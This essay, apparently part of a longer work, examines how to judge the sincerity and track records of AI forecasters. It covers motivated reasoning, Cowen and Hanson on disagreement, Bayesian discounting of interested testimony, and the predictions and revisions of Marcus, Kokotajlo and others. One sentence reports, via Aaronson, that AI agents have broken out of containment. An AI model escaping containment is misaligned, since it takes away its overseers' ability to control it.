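People who call an opponent insincere may mean any of three things. The opponent may be lying. The opponent may believe the claim, but partly because it is convenient, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Or the opponent may have reached the belief honestly and then got a job because of it, so that anyone who listens to people in such jobs hears mostly from believers.

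O'Sullivan's essay includes all three. The phrase "politics masked as predictions" sounds like an accusation of lying. O'Sullivan also writes that believers often staff the companies' safety teams, which is selection, and that young researchers move towards superintelligence because the money and prestige are there. Such researchers may be sincere, so evidence that companies hire believers is not evidence that anyone is lying.

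These explanations predict different behavior. If people are lying, their private words and plans will not match their public statements. For example, ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company publicly cast doubt on it. If people's interests are biasing their reasoning, their private and public views will match, but those views will tend to change when their interests do. If selection is the explanation, people will have held their views before they took the job and will mostly keep them after they leave.

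Hiring can make an opinion more common in a company than in its profession without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers expect superintelligence soon. A company that appeals to believers hires 50 of them and 50 of the other 900. Half its staff now expect superintelligence soon, compared with a tenth of the profession. An outsider who took the company's internal opinion as evidence would be misled, although everyone there was honest. But the believers could still be right, since how the company hired them doesn't affect the reasons they already had.

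### Cowen and Hanson on honest disagreement

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson make a more general accusation in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). They call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because people break standards of reasoning that they expect others to keep. A person can be dishonest in this sense without ever telling a lie. The argument runs as follows:

1. Two people who want only the truth, and who would believe the same things if they had the same information, should not knowingly go on disagreeing. This extends Aumann's theorem to people who reason less perfectly than the theorem requires.
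2. Real people do go on disagreeing, and predictably. Suppose that John and Mary glimpse a car, and that he thinks it is six years old and she thinks it is three. Mary can usually predict that John's next estimate will still be above three. If John were making full use of her opinion, she could not tell in which direction he would differ from it.
3. Lying does not explain this, because most people feel sure that they believe what they say. Ignorance of the theory does not explain it either, because academics who accept the theory still disagree, even with one another.
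4. The best explanation is that people assume from the start that they reason better than others. Chance influences, such as a person's mood or the way they first heard about a subject, then give them different opinions, and the assumption keeps them from correcting the difference.
5. People condemn this kind of self-favouring belief in others. They complain, for example, about a school administrator who thinks his own son deserves the prize.
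6. Most disagreements therefore involve people breaking a standard that they apply to everyone else.

Surveys support the fourth step. In one, 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half the sociologists who replied expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field.

The argument applies equally to both sides because it relies on the fact that they disagree, not on anything about the subject. It applies to Kokotajlo and Erdil just as it does to two people arguing about a car. Only one party may be at fault, but the disagreement does not show which, and each will be sure it is the other.

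Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare honest people are in this demanding sense. If a fraction *f* of *N* people are honest, and everyone has *C* long conversations with people chosen at random, the number of honest pairs who find each other is about

*f*² × *C* × *N* / 2.

If two billion people have 100 conversations each and one person in 10,000 is honest, there should be 1,000 pairs of honest people who no longer disagree about anything that touches their pride. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart from cult members and devoted fans, whose agreement has a more obvious cause. They conclude that such honest people are extremely rare or cannot recognise one another, and that readers have little reason to think themselves exceptions. The estimate is crude, since Cowen and Hanson might never hear of a pair who had quietly stopped disagreeing.

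A person can escape the charge by accepting that it is reasonable to favour one's own judgement, provided they stop criticising others for doing the same. Two honest people can also keep disagreeing simply because one wrongly suspects the other of bad faith and so discounts whatever the other says.

Cowen and Hanson list possible signs of self-deception for people who want to do better, including self-interest, strong emotion, and an unwillingness to consider opposing arguments. But they warn that self-deceivers will emphasise whichever signs count against their opponents. For instance, a sceptic can point to an AI researcher's company shares, and the researcher can point to the sceptic's irritation.

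### What a motive proves

A simple calculation shows how far self-interest should reduce the weight of someone's word. An onlooker starts with even odds that superintelligence will arrive soon, and then asks a witness. A disinterested witness says "soon" with probability 0.8 if that is true and 0.2 if it is false. An interested witness says "soon" 90 per cent of the time either way. The onlooker may also be unable to tell which kind of witness this is, and think each equally likely. The chance of hearing "soon" is then

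(0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85 if it is true, and

(0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55 if it is false.

After hearing "soon", the onlooker should believe it with probability 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.55), or about 61 per cent.

| Witness | Chance of "soon" if true | Chance of "soon" if false | Onlooker's belief after "soon" | Onlooker's belief after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |
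| Interested | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% | 50% |
| Could be either | 0.85 | 0.55 | 61% | 25% |

The answer is 61 per cent, below the midpoint of 65 between 80 and 50, because interested witnesses say "soon" more often. An onlooker who hears the word should therefore raise the chance that this witness is interested from 50 per cent to 64.

In this example, a motive to say "soon" never pushes the onlooker's estimate below 50 per cent. The word of a witness with that motive is not evidence either way. It would count against an early arrival only if the witness said "soon" more often when it was false than when it was true. It is therefore a mistake to argue that superintelligence is unlikely because AI companies profit from predicting it.

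The last column shows the value of statements against the speaker's interest. If the witness who could be either kind says "not soon", the onlooker's belief falls to 25 per cent, almost as far as if a disinterested witness had said it. An AI executive who predicts a long wait therefore deserves more attention than one who predicts a short wait. Likewise, an academic whose colleagues mock talk of superintelligence deserves more attention for taking it seriously than for dismissing it.

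The discount applies only to claims that others must take on trust. Alpöge's employer benefits from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but anyone can check the proof by computer, and the result is the same whatever his motives are. METR's assessment of Anthropic contains both kinds of claim. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks questioned METR's independence in September. That is a reason for caution about the judgements that rest on evidence METR could not publish, but much less reason to doubt the published calculations, which other people can redo.

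### Evidence of sincerity

Actions can reveal beliefs that words do not. An action is good evidence that someone believes a claim if a believer would be much more likely to do it than a non-believer. The action usually has to involve some sacrifice, because a non-believer could easily do something that required none.

In September, when Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development, Sacks told them to slow down themselves, without first asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. This is some evidence of sincerity, because a company in a close race can lose customers and researchers by waiting. But six weeks is short, and a company that wanted strict laws for everyone would also benefit from seeming restrained. The delay was mainly a response to danger, so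 it suggests that Anthropic expects its next model to be powerful, but not that it expects superintelligence by any particular year.

Private words and actions are harder to stage than public ones. Axios reported in November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and VandeHei and Allen add that some wanted to stop training new ones. This is the reverse of what happened at ExxonMobil, since the staff's private views seem to be at least as strong as the companies' public ones. It counts against the idea that executives are inventing a story their own engineers don't believe. Spending can point the other way, as Patel argued in 2025 about the companies' payments for teaching models Excel.

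A financial motive can't explain statements made before there was money in them. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Bostrom was writing about the timing of superintelligence in the 1990s, when no company could raise billions by promising it. On the other side, Dreyfus was attacking AI long before anyone could sell a rival to language models. None of them was protecting an investment, though all could gain attention. Cowen and Hanson note that people show off their intelligence by inventing original positions and defending them. The early date of a statement is also not evidence of the motives of people who repeat it today.

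Bets attach a price to a stated probability. Someone who claims to be 90 per cent sure of an event should be glad to risk $800 to win $200, because the average gain is

0.9 × $200 − 0.1 × $800 = $100.

Someone who secretly gives the event only an even chance would lose $300 on average by taking the bet, and so has a reason to refuse. The test works poorly for the very rich, who may think $300 a small price for publicity, and for anyone who expects money to matter little after superintelligence arrives. How much a bet reveals also depends on its terms, such as the definition of the event.

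A risky action can reveal what someone believes and also give them a new interest in being right. When LeCun left Meta to work on a different method, he showed that he meant what he had said about language models, but he now has a company that depends on his being right. The founders of Anthropic are in the same position on the other side of the debate. Actions like these are good evidence of what people believed when they took the risk, but weaker evidence that they would notice today if they were wrong.

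### Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. The German broadcaster DW reported that he said on Twitter he had left to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He told an interviewer that he could not do this while Google was paying him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*. People often cite his departure as proof that the warnings about AI are sincere.

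Hinton's departure from Google removes one reason to doubt his sincerity, since he no longer had a salary that depended on the success of the company's AI. His warnings also reflected badly on his achievements. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because of how people might misuse it, and few scientists would say that just to impress an audience.

Geoffrey Hinton probably gave up less by leaving Google than most employees would have. He was 75, and he gave his age as one of his reasons. He had worked there only part-time for a decade, according to WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*, and Google had bought his company for $44 million in 2013. Many people in that position would have retired whatever they thought of AI. A 35-year-old researcher who gave up a large salary and unvested shares would be providing stronger evidence of sincerity.

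Hinton seems to have understood that people discount testimony from those with a stake in the matter. NDTV's *'Godfather Of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Quits Google* reports that another reason he gave for leaving was that people would find his praise of Google "more credible" once he no longer worked there.

Most of what he said concerned dangers such as false images, lost jobs and criminals with powerful tools. Machines less capable than people could cause all of these. But Sara Brown of the MIT Sloan School of Management reports that he had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, and he told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but "soon may be". His departure makes it more likely that he believed this. Whether he was right depends on the evidence that changed his mind, and his departure does not strengthen that evidence.

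### The employees' statement of July 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, two of OpenAI's most senior researchers; and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI.

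O'Sullivan thinks such a statement is good for business because investors will take it to mean that the companies are close to something enormous. But the signers were also asking for a way to slow the work their salaries and shares depend on. An employee who cared only about money would have to weigh the publicity against the risk that the government would act.

Signing required little sacrifice. Nobody had to resign, give up shares or promise to slow down, and the signers were requesting tools that someone might use later. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders had signed, so employees there were not defying their boss by signing, and some may have found it more awkward to refuse. A signature from someone whose managers opposed the statement would be more informative.

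The statement also says that the signers had not slowed down because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to do so alone. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that a sincere believer might keep working at full speed, as a cynic would. The companies' failure to stop is therefore poor evidence of whether the signers are sincere.

The signers agreed that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, but they did not endorse a date. Some added comments, which express different views. Zhao thought that the companies would very soon have AI able to beat the most capable humans by nearly any measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote only about what should follow *if* AI proves as transformative as electricity, which is roughly what Narayanan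 and Kapoor expect of a normal technology. A person could sign for either reason, so it is a mistake to count the 1,171 signatures as votes for the early arrival of superintelligence. The list also does not show how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign.

The statement is most useful against the charge of lying. More than a thousand people at competing companies would find it hard to maintain a pretence about their own work, especially as many will later change jobs or fall out with their employers. The statement is much weaker evidence against motivated reasoning and selection effects. People who own shares in an AI company, or who joined it because they already expected superintelligence, could sign sincerely and still be wrong.

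## Judging individuals by their predictions and revisions

Sincere people can be badly wrong, so an onlooker who has ruled out lying still has to decide whose judgement to trust. Scores for whole groups of forecasters have not settled that. But people who comment on AI for years leave a trail of predictions that anyone can check. The check should be the same for sceptics and proponents:

1. Identify which claim the person makes: that smarter-than-human machines are possible, likely, near, or quick to transform the world.
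2. Collect the person's dated predictions before looking up what happened, so that the outcomes cannot influence the choice.
3. Score the predictions that have a clear answer.
4. Set the vague ones aside, as neither hits nor misses.
5. Work out how well a simple rule would have done, such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues".

The second step is difficult with famous people, because everyone knows roughly how their best-known predictions turned out. The next best thing is to score every item on lists of predictions that the person published in advance. The sceptic Gary Marcus and the proponent Daniel Kokotajlo have both published enough for this.

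### Gary Marcus

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that AGI is near or that present methods will lead to it, though he does not call it impossible. He writes in *Review of past predictions* that he expects AI to overcome its weaknesses someday, but that current techniques have not been adequate.

His best-known prediction is the title of a March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that "scaling laws", the regular improvements that come from giving a model more data and computing power, were generalisations that would hold only for a time. He thinks events confirmed this in late 2024, when industry insiders began to say that the gains from pure scaling were running out. But the title gives no date or measure, so it belongs with the vague predictions, and whether it was right depends on what he meant by a wall. He was arguably right if he meant that bigger models would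 not be enough by themselves, because developers came to rely on reasoning models as well. But if he meant that progress was about to stop, he was wrong, since models have improved faster since 2024 than before.

His predictions for single years are easier to score. For 2024 he expected many models at about the level of GPT-4 but no GPT-5, a price war, no reliable cure for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and modest profits. All of that was about right. He also reports his failures. He had not been sure that OpenAI would get another big round of funding, but investors then valued it at over $150 billion, and he admits that he was "flat out wrong about investors".

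Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by how confident he was. By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions came true. If "high confidence" means about 90 per cent, a well-calibrated person would expect 15 or 16. An outside review, *2025 in AI predictions*, checked one prediction, that no single system would manage more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of the year, and agreed with him. He did less well on a medium-confidence prediction that the valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025. OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October.

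The "nothing changes" rule would have done almost as well as Marcus. Many of his high-confidence predictions were that something would continue, such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or weak regulation in the United States. Someone extending the trend in AI's abilities would not have expected AGI in 2025 either. Marcus's record shows a realistic sense of how much changes in a year, which Elon Musk lacked when he guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. But because Marcus mostly predicted continuations, his record cannot show whether he would recognise the year the trend changes.

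His main predictions for 2026 were that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, that household robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that people would look back on 2025 as the peak of a financial bubble. He added that valuations might rise before they fell, which makes the bubble prediction hard to refute, but it looks good so far. On 16 November, Marcus (2026) noted in *Game over, man?* that shares in the software company Oracle had fallen about 61 per cent since he called its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble" in September 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*, the wider market then dropped so far that President Trump stepped in to reinstate Jensen Huang as head of NVIDIA.

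Marcus has argued since 2023 that AI companies would have similar products, cut prices and struggle to make a profit, and in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) says this has happened. Even if he is right about that, he could still be wrong about AGI. Investors can lose fortunes on a technology that works, as they did on railways, so a crash is poor evidence about what machines will be able to do. A crash would affect when AGI arrives mainly because companies with less money buy fewer chips.

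The mathematical results of 2026 were a harder test for him. When OpenAI released a batch of proofs in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or might have no use outside mathematics, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. He was more definite after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says it does not mean AGI has arrived. Alpöge guided the work for months, and it depended on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which has no equivalent in medicine or business. Marcus adds that he predicted in 2024 that methods with checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields.

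That prediction was good and more specific than his talk of a wall. His comparison with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes most of Anthropic's software. He also objected to the proof's length, but within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

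### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has also committed himself to a test that he cannot reinterpret later. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expects fast progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same with a new novel
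- write short biographies without inventing anything
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize
- turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check.

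If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage is risking ten times as much as he can win, so on the money alone the bet is worth taking only if his chance of winning, *p*, satisfies

*p* × $2,000 ≥ (1 − *p*) × $20,000, so *p* ≥ 91 per cent.

To take the bet, Marcus needs only to think that Brundage has less than a 91 per cent chance of winning. Readers can therefore learn a lot about Brundage's confidence from the terms but almost nothing about Marcus's, and the two men warn them not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both have promised to donate their own sum whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities, and the main thing each man risks is his reputation.

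In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. Even if it does all six tasks that an ordinary adult or a professional could do, and the conversion of proofs, it must still produce a book, a screenplay or a discovery of the highest quality. The Riemann proof probably won't count as the discovery, because the bet requires "little or no human involvement".

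One reader commented that those last achievements are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. If Marcus wins seven tasks to three, his victory will therefore be weak evidence about whether AGI exists by most definitions. A loss would be much more informative, because both men agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo accepts all four of the proponents' claims. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. He foresaw models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports. He also expected companies in 2024 to refine their models instead of training much larger ones. Marcus, on the other side of the debate, predicted something similar for that year.

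He underestimated some developments and overestimated others. He thought AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already beating most of its human opponents in 2022. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to reshape politics more than they seem to have, and Marcus admits to a similar mistake about misinformation. Williams thinks the story has "held up surprisingly well", and most people who have evaluated it agree.

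The 2021 story stopped before the most important part, though. Kokotajlo had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but "chickened out", as he put it when he introduced *AI 2027* to an online forum. The story is therefore a record of his predictions about language models and the industry around them, and does not show that he can predict when machines will surpass people.

The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent soon afterwards. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave an even chance, were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggests thinking of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning they saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

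In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 part of the scenario they had co-written. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75 per cent in July. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent at the start, but they thought it fairer to average by category and led with the lower figure. They should have expected a pace below 100 per cent, because the scenario was deliberately fast.

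| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion by the end of 2025 | about $20 billion |
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was, in October |
| AI agents appear but struggle to win wide use | broadly correct |

They also found that AI helped AI research less in 2025 than the scenario had implied, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was helping at the start.

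Forecasts of METR's time horizon can be compared with a simple trend. The horizon doubled about every 210 days until 2024 and about every 135 days in 2025, according to Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Over a full year, the old trend gives growth of 2^(365/210), or 3.3 times, and the actual pace gives 2^(365/135), or 6.5 times. Someone who had extended the old trend would have expected about half the growth that occurred.

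Whether Kokotajlo's team did better depends on which of its forecasts counts. Progress on METR's measure (at 80 per cent success) matched a central run of the team's April 2025 model almost exactly. But the graph the team published with the scenario contained an error and rose too steeply, and actual progress was only 66 per cent as fast as it showed. The graph should count, because a scorer collecting predictions in advance would have had only that. Judged by the graph, the team overestimated progress on this measure, while the old trend underestimated it.

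Some critics complained that the team's statistical model mostly restated the team's assumptions. Several different curves fitted the same few data points, so the model gave people who already doubted a rapid take-off no reason to change their minds. Another critic published rival predictions with a date attached, so they can be tested in the same way as Kokotajlo's. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that by the end of that year people will agree that language models have reached a plateau, and that AI will still be unable to write clever prose or come up with great business ideas. The prediction of a plateau looks poor after the events of 2026, but it has another year to run.

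### Luck and fame

Suppose 1,000 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. About 11 of them will get nine or ten right, but those 11 will average about five right on their next ten. Famous forecasters' success is partly luck of this kind, because people pick them out after their predictions have come true.

The 2021 story became famous largely because so much of it came true, and few people reread the forecasts from that year that failed. *AI 2027* had a large audience from the day it appeared, before anyone could know whether it was right. Its record is therefore better evidence of Kokotajlo's skill, and it is good but less remarkable than the earlier story's. One would expect some decline if luck had helped the first time. He may also have lost an advantage, since few people were extrapolating the trends in language models in 2021 and thousands were by 2025.

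The same caution applies to Marcus. People remember his phrase "hitting a wall" because journalists repeated it when scaling seemed to falter in late 2024. His yearly lists of predictions are a fairer test, because he already had a large following when he published them.

Fame also affects which kinds of error people notice. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the 2025 forecasts it could score had overestimated AI, whereas forecasters in surveys and tournaments usually underestimated AI's test scores. It also notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot to happen. One of them gave a 60 per cent chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That forecast failed, but an OpenAI model helped to solve one in September 2026, so the forecaster had understood something that most experts had missed.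 A single year's score hides this, which is a reason to look at several years together.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

People also judge forecasters by whether they change their minds. Proponents and sceptics both praise a convert to their own side for following the evidence. A better test is to look at all of a person's revisions and the reasons for each.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project publish theirs. The milestones in Kokotajlo's forecasts changed over time, so the dates are only roughly comparable:

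| When he gave it | Milestone | Date for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around January 2026 | AI replaces all of a company's programmers | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI replaces all of a company's programmers | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

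The dates moved later for a year and a half and then earlier again. Eli Lifland, who has usually given later dates than Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AI that outperforms top experts from 2033 to 2035 during the second half of 2025, after the team corrected and then rebuilt its model. In the spring of 2026 both men moved their dates for automated programming earlier by more than a year, and the AI Futures Project reminded readers that it had promised to revise "in both directions". In August 2025 Greenblatt, another proponent, wrote that the very fast progress he had thought possible that year had not appeared. This record counts against the charge that proponents respond only to evidence that suits them.

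The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from the assessment that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 now range from 35 to 65 per cent.

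A result that a model considered so unlikely is also evidence against the model. Suppose an onlooker was 80 per cent sure that the model was roughly right, and thinks a better one would have given the result a 40 per cent chance. Afterwards, the onlooker's confidence in the model should be

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 29 per cent.

One of the methods Lifland and colleagues used in November still relies on the old model, but selects the runs that happen to match METR's estimate. Those runs put the superhuman AI researcher at around February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, which do not depend on that model in the same way, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 and are better support for the group's new dates. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. They also said that they had published quickly because the matter was urgent,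 and that there might be errors.

### Patel, Sentinel and Hofstadter

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind at about the same time. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, or possibly as early as 2027. He attributes the change to three months of arguing with people, the rapid progress of AI in subjects with checkable answers, and METR's findings at Anthropic. He still thinks that models learn poorly on the job, but no longer expects this to keep them from automating AI research.

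Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The article links the new forecasts to signs that AI is speeding up AI research and might create a runaway loop.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, revised his view in 2023. He had believed for decades that machines could in principle rival the human mind, but that this was too far off to worry about. In June 2022 he called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" after it gave solemn answers to nonsensical questions. A year later he said in an interview that machines might soon surpass people, and that it was traumatic to see some of his core beliefs collapse. Progress in chess, Go, translation and finally language models had come sooner than he expected. He had also explained the mind in terms of loops that refer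 back to themselves, and could not see how a network whose signals run in only one direction could think so well.

Hofstadter's change of mind is good evidence that GPT-4 surprised a thoughtful sceptic, and he had no financial reason to say so. It is weaker evidence about dates, because he had no detailed forecast before or after. People who give up a lifelong view attract more attention than people who keep one, so the well-known converts are not a fair sample. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's report for their November 2026 revisions, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

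A change of mind is most impressive when the person said beforehand what would cause it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago many of his colleagues dismissed talk of AI taking over the world, a claim about danger as well as timing. They said they would worry when AI agents broke out of containment or solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, holds himself to the old standard. He objects to people who doubt that AI can achieve something, claim after it does that nobody ever doubted it, and then name a new achievement that would really convince them. Marcus's bet commits him to fixed criteria until the end of 2027.

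### Why revisions should be unpredictable

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. Suppose *p* is today's probability that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and a report is due that will be either alarming or reassuring. For a consistent forecaster,

*p* = P(alarming) × (*p* after an alarming report) + P(reassuring) × (*p* after a reassuring one).

Someone whose estimate is 30 per cent might think there is a one-in-four chance of an alarming report that would raise it to 60. A reassuring report must then lower it to 20, because 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30. If the person would stay at 30 after a reassuring report, today's estimate should be 37.5 per cent. Sound forecasters can still expect most of their revisions to be small and downward, if occasional large rises balance them.

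The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, but people usually quote a median date, which naturally gets later while nothing happens. For example, a forecaster might think that superintelligence has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, with a median date ten years away. If it doesn't arrive in the first year, the median is still ten years away, so the date has moved a year later without the forecaster having made a mistake. The probability of arrival by the original date has fallen from 50 per cent to 46. This fall is balanced by the 7 per cent chance that superintelligence would arrive in the first year, which would have raised the probability to 100.

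Medians that keep moving earlier therefore suggest that people reacted too little before. The AI Impacts survey's date for HLMI moved earlier in both 2022 and 2023. One person's revisions are seldom strong evidence of underreaction. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, three in a row would all go the same way a quarter of the time, and five in a row one time in 16. Also, if superintelligence does arrive in 2028, even a perfect forecaster who began at 10 per cent will have revised upwards a long way.

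Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies much the same reasoning to people who changed their minds in November. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, and he asks what people expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to show. He argues that anyone who expected it to confirm the company's account should have changed their mind months earlier. This is mostly right, but Anthropic had a stake in its account, so outside confirmation gave some further evidence to people who had reasonably discounted the company's word.

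### Overreaction

Someone who has revised their forecasts too slowly several times may overcorrect and start revising them too fast. Mowshowitz thinks the moves towards earlier dates were in the right direction, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50 per cent.

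Tadepalli (2026) makes a more detailed case for restraint in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. An earlier article by Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings on how fast AI research is becoming automated. Many sceptics accept that this research may be automated soon but doubt that automated researchers could quickly master work in other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence on that. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers unusually large amounts of computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration that might otherwise be attributed to AI.

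Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. The median researcher at OpenAI would give up only 40 per cent of the staff, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked what people would give up to use the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2, so this figure excludes any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself.

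Tadepalli calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric" and mentions some evidence on the other side. Google DeepMind's new models had caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks, which would be hard to explain if self-accelerating research were giving Anthropic and OpenAI a growing advantage. A forecaster who moved their estimate by several years because of METR's report should have moved it at least a little in the other direction because of DeepMind's progress.

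Vivid events can sway both proponents and sceptics. In the same month, some proponents took the Riemann proof as a sign that everything was about to change, and some sceptics took the fall in share prices as a sign that the enterprise was collapsing. The proof is much better evidence about what machines can do, but neither event shows how soon machines will surpass people at nearly all intellectual work.

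A forecaster's revisions can be checked numerically for overreaction. If a sound forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squares of all the changes until the answer is known should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). For a starting probability of 50 per cent, that is 0.25. A forecaster who goes from 50 to 80, back to 50, up to 80 and back to 50 has a total of 4 × 0.3² = 0.36 before the answer is known. This can happen once by chance, but someone who does it on question after question is responding to noise. Nobody can run the check on most public forecasters, because they publish median dates and change the milestone from one update to the next, as the AI Futures Project has done. Forecasters could make the check possible by stating every few months the probability that one clearly defined kind of AI will exist by one fixed date.
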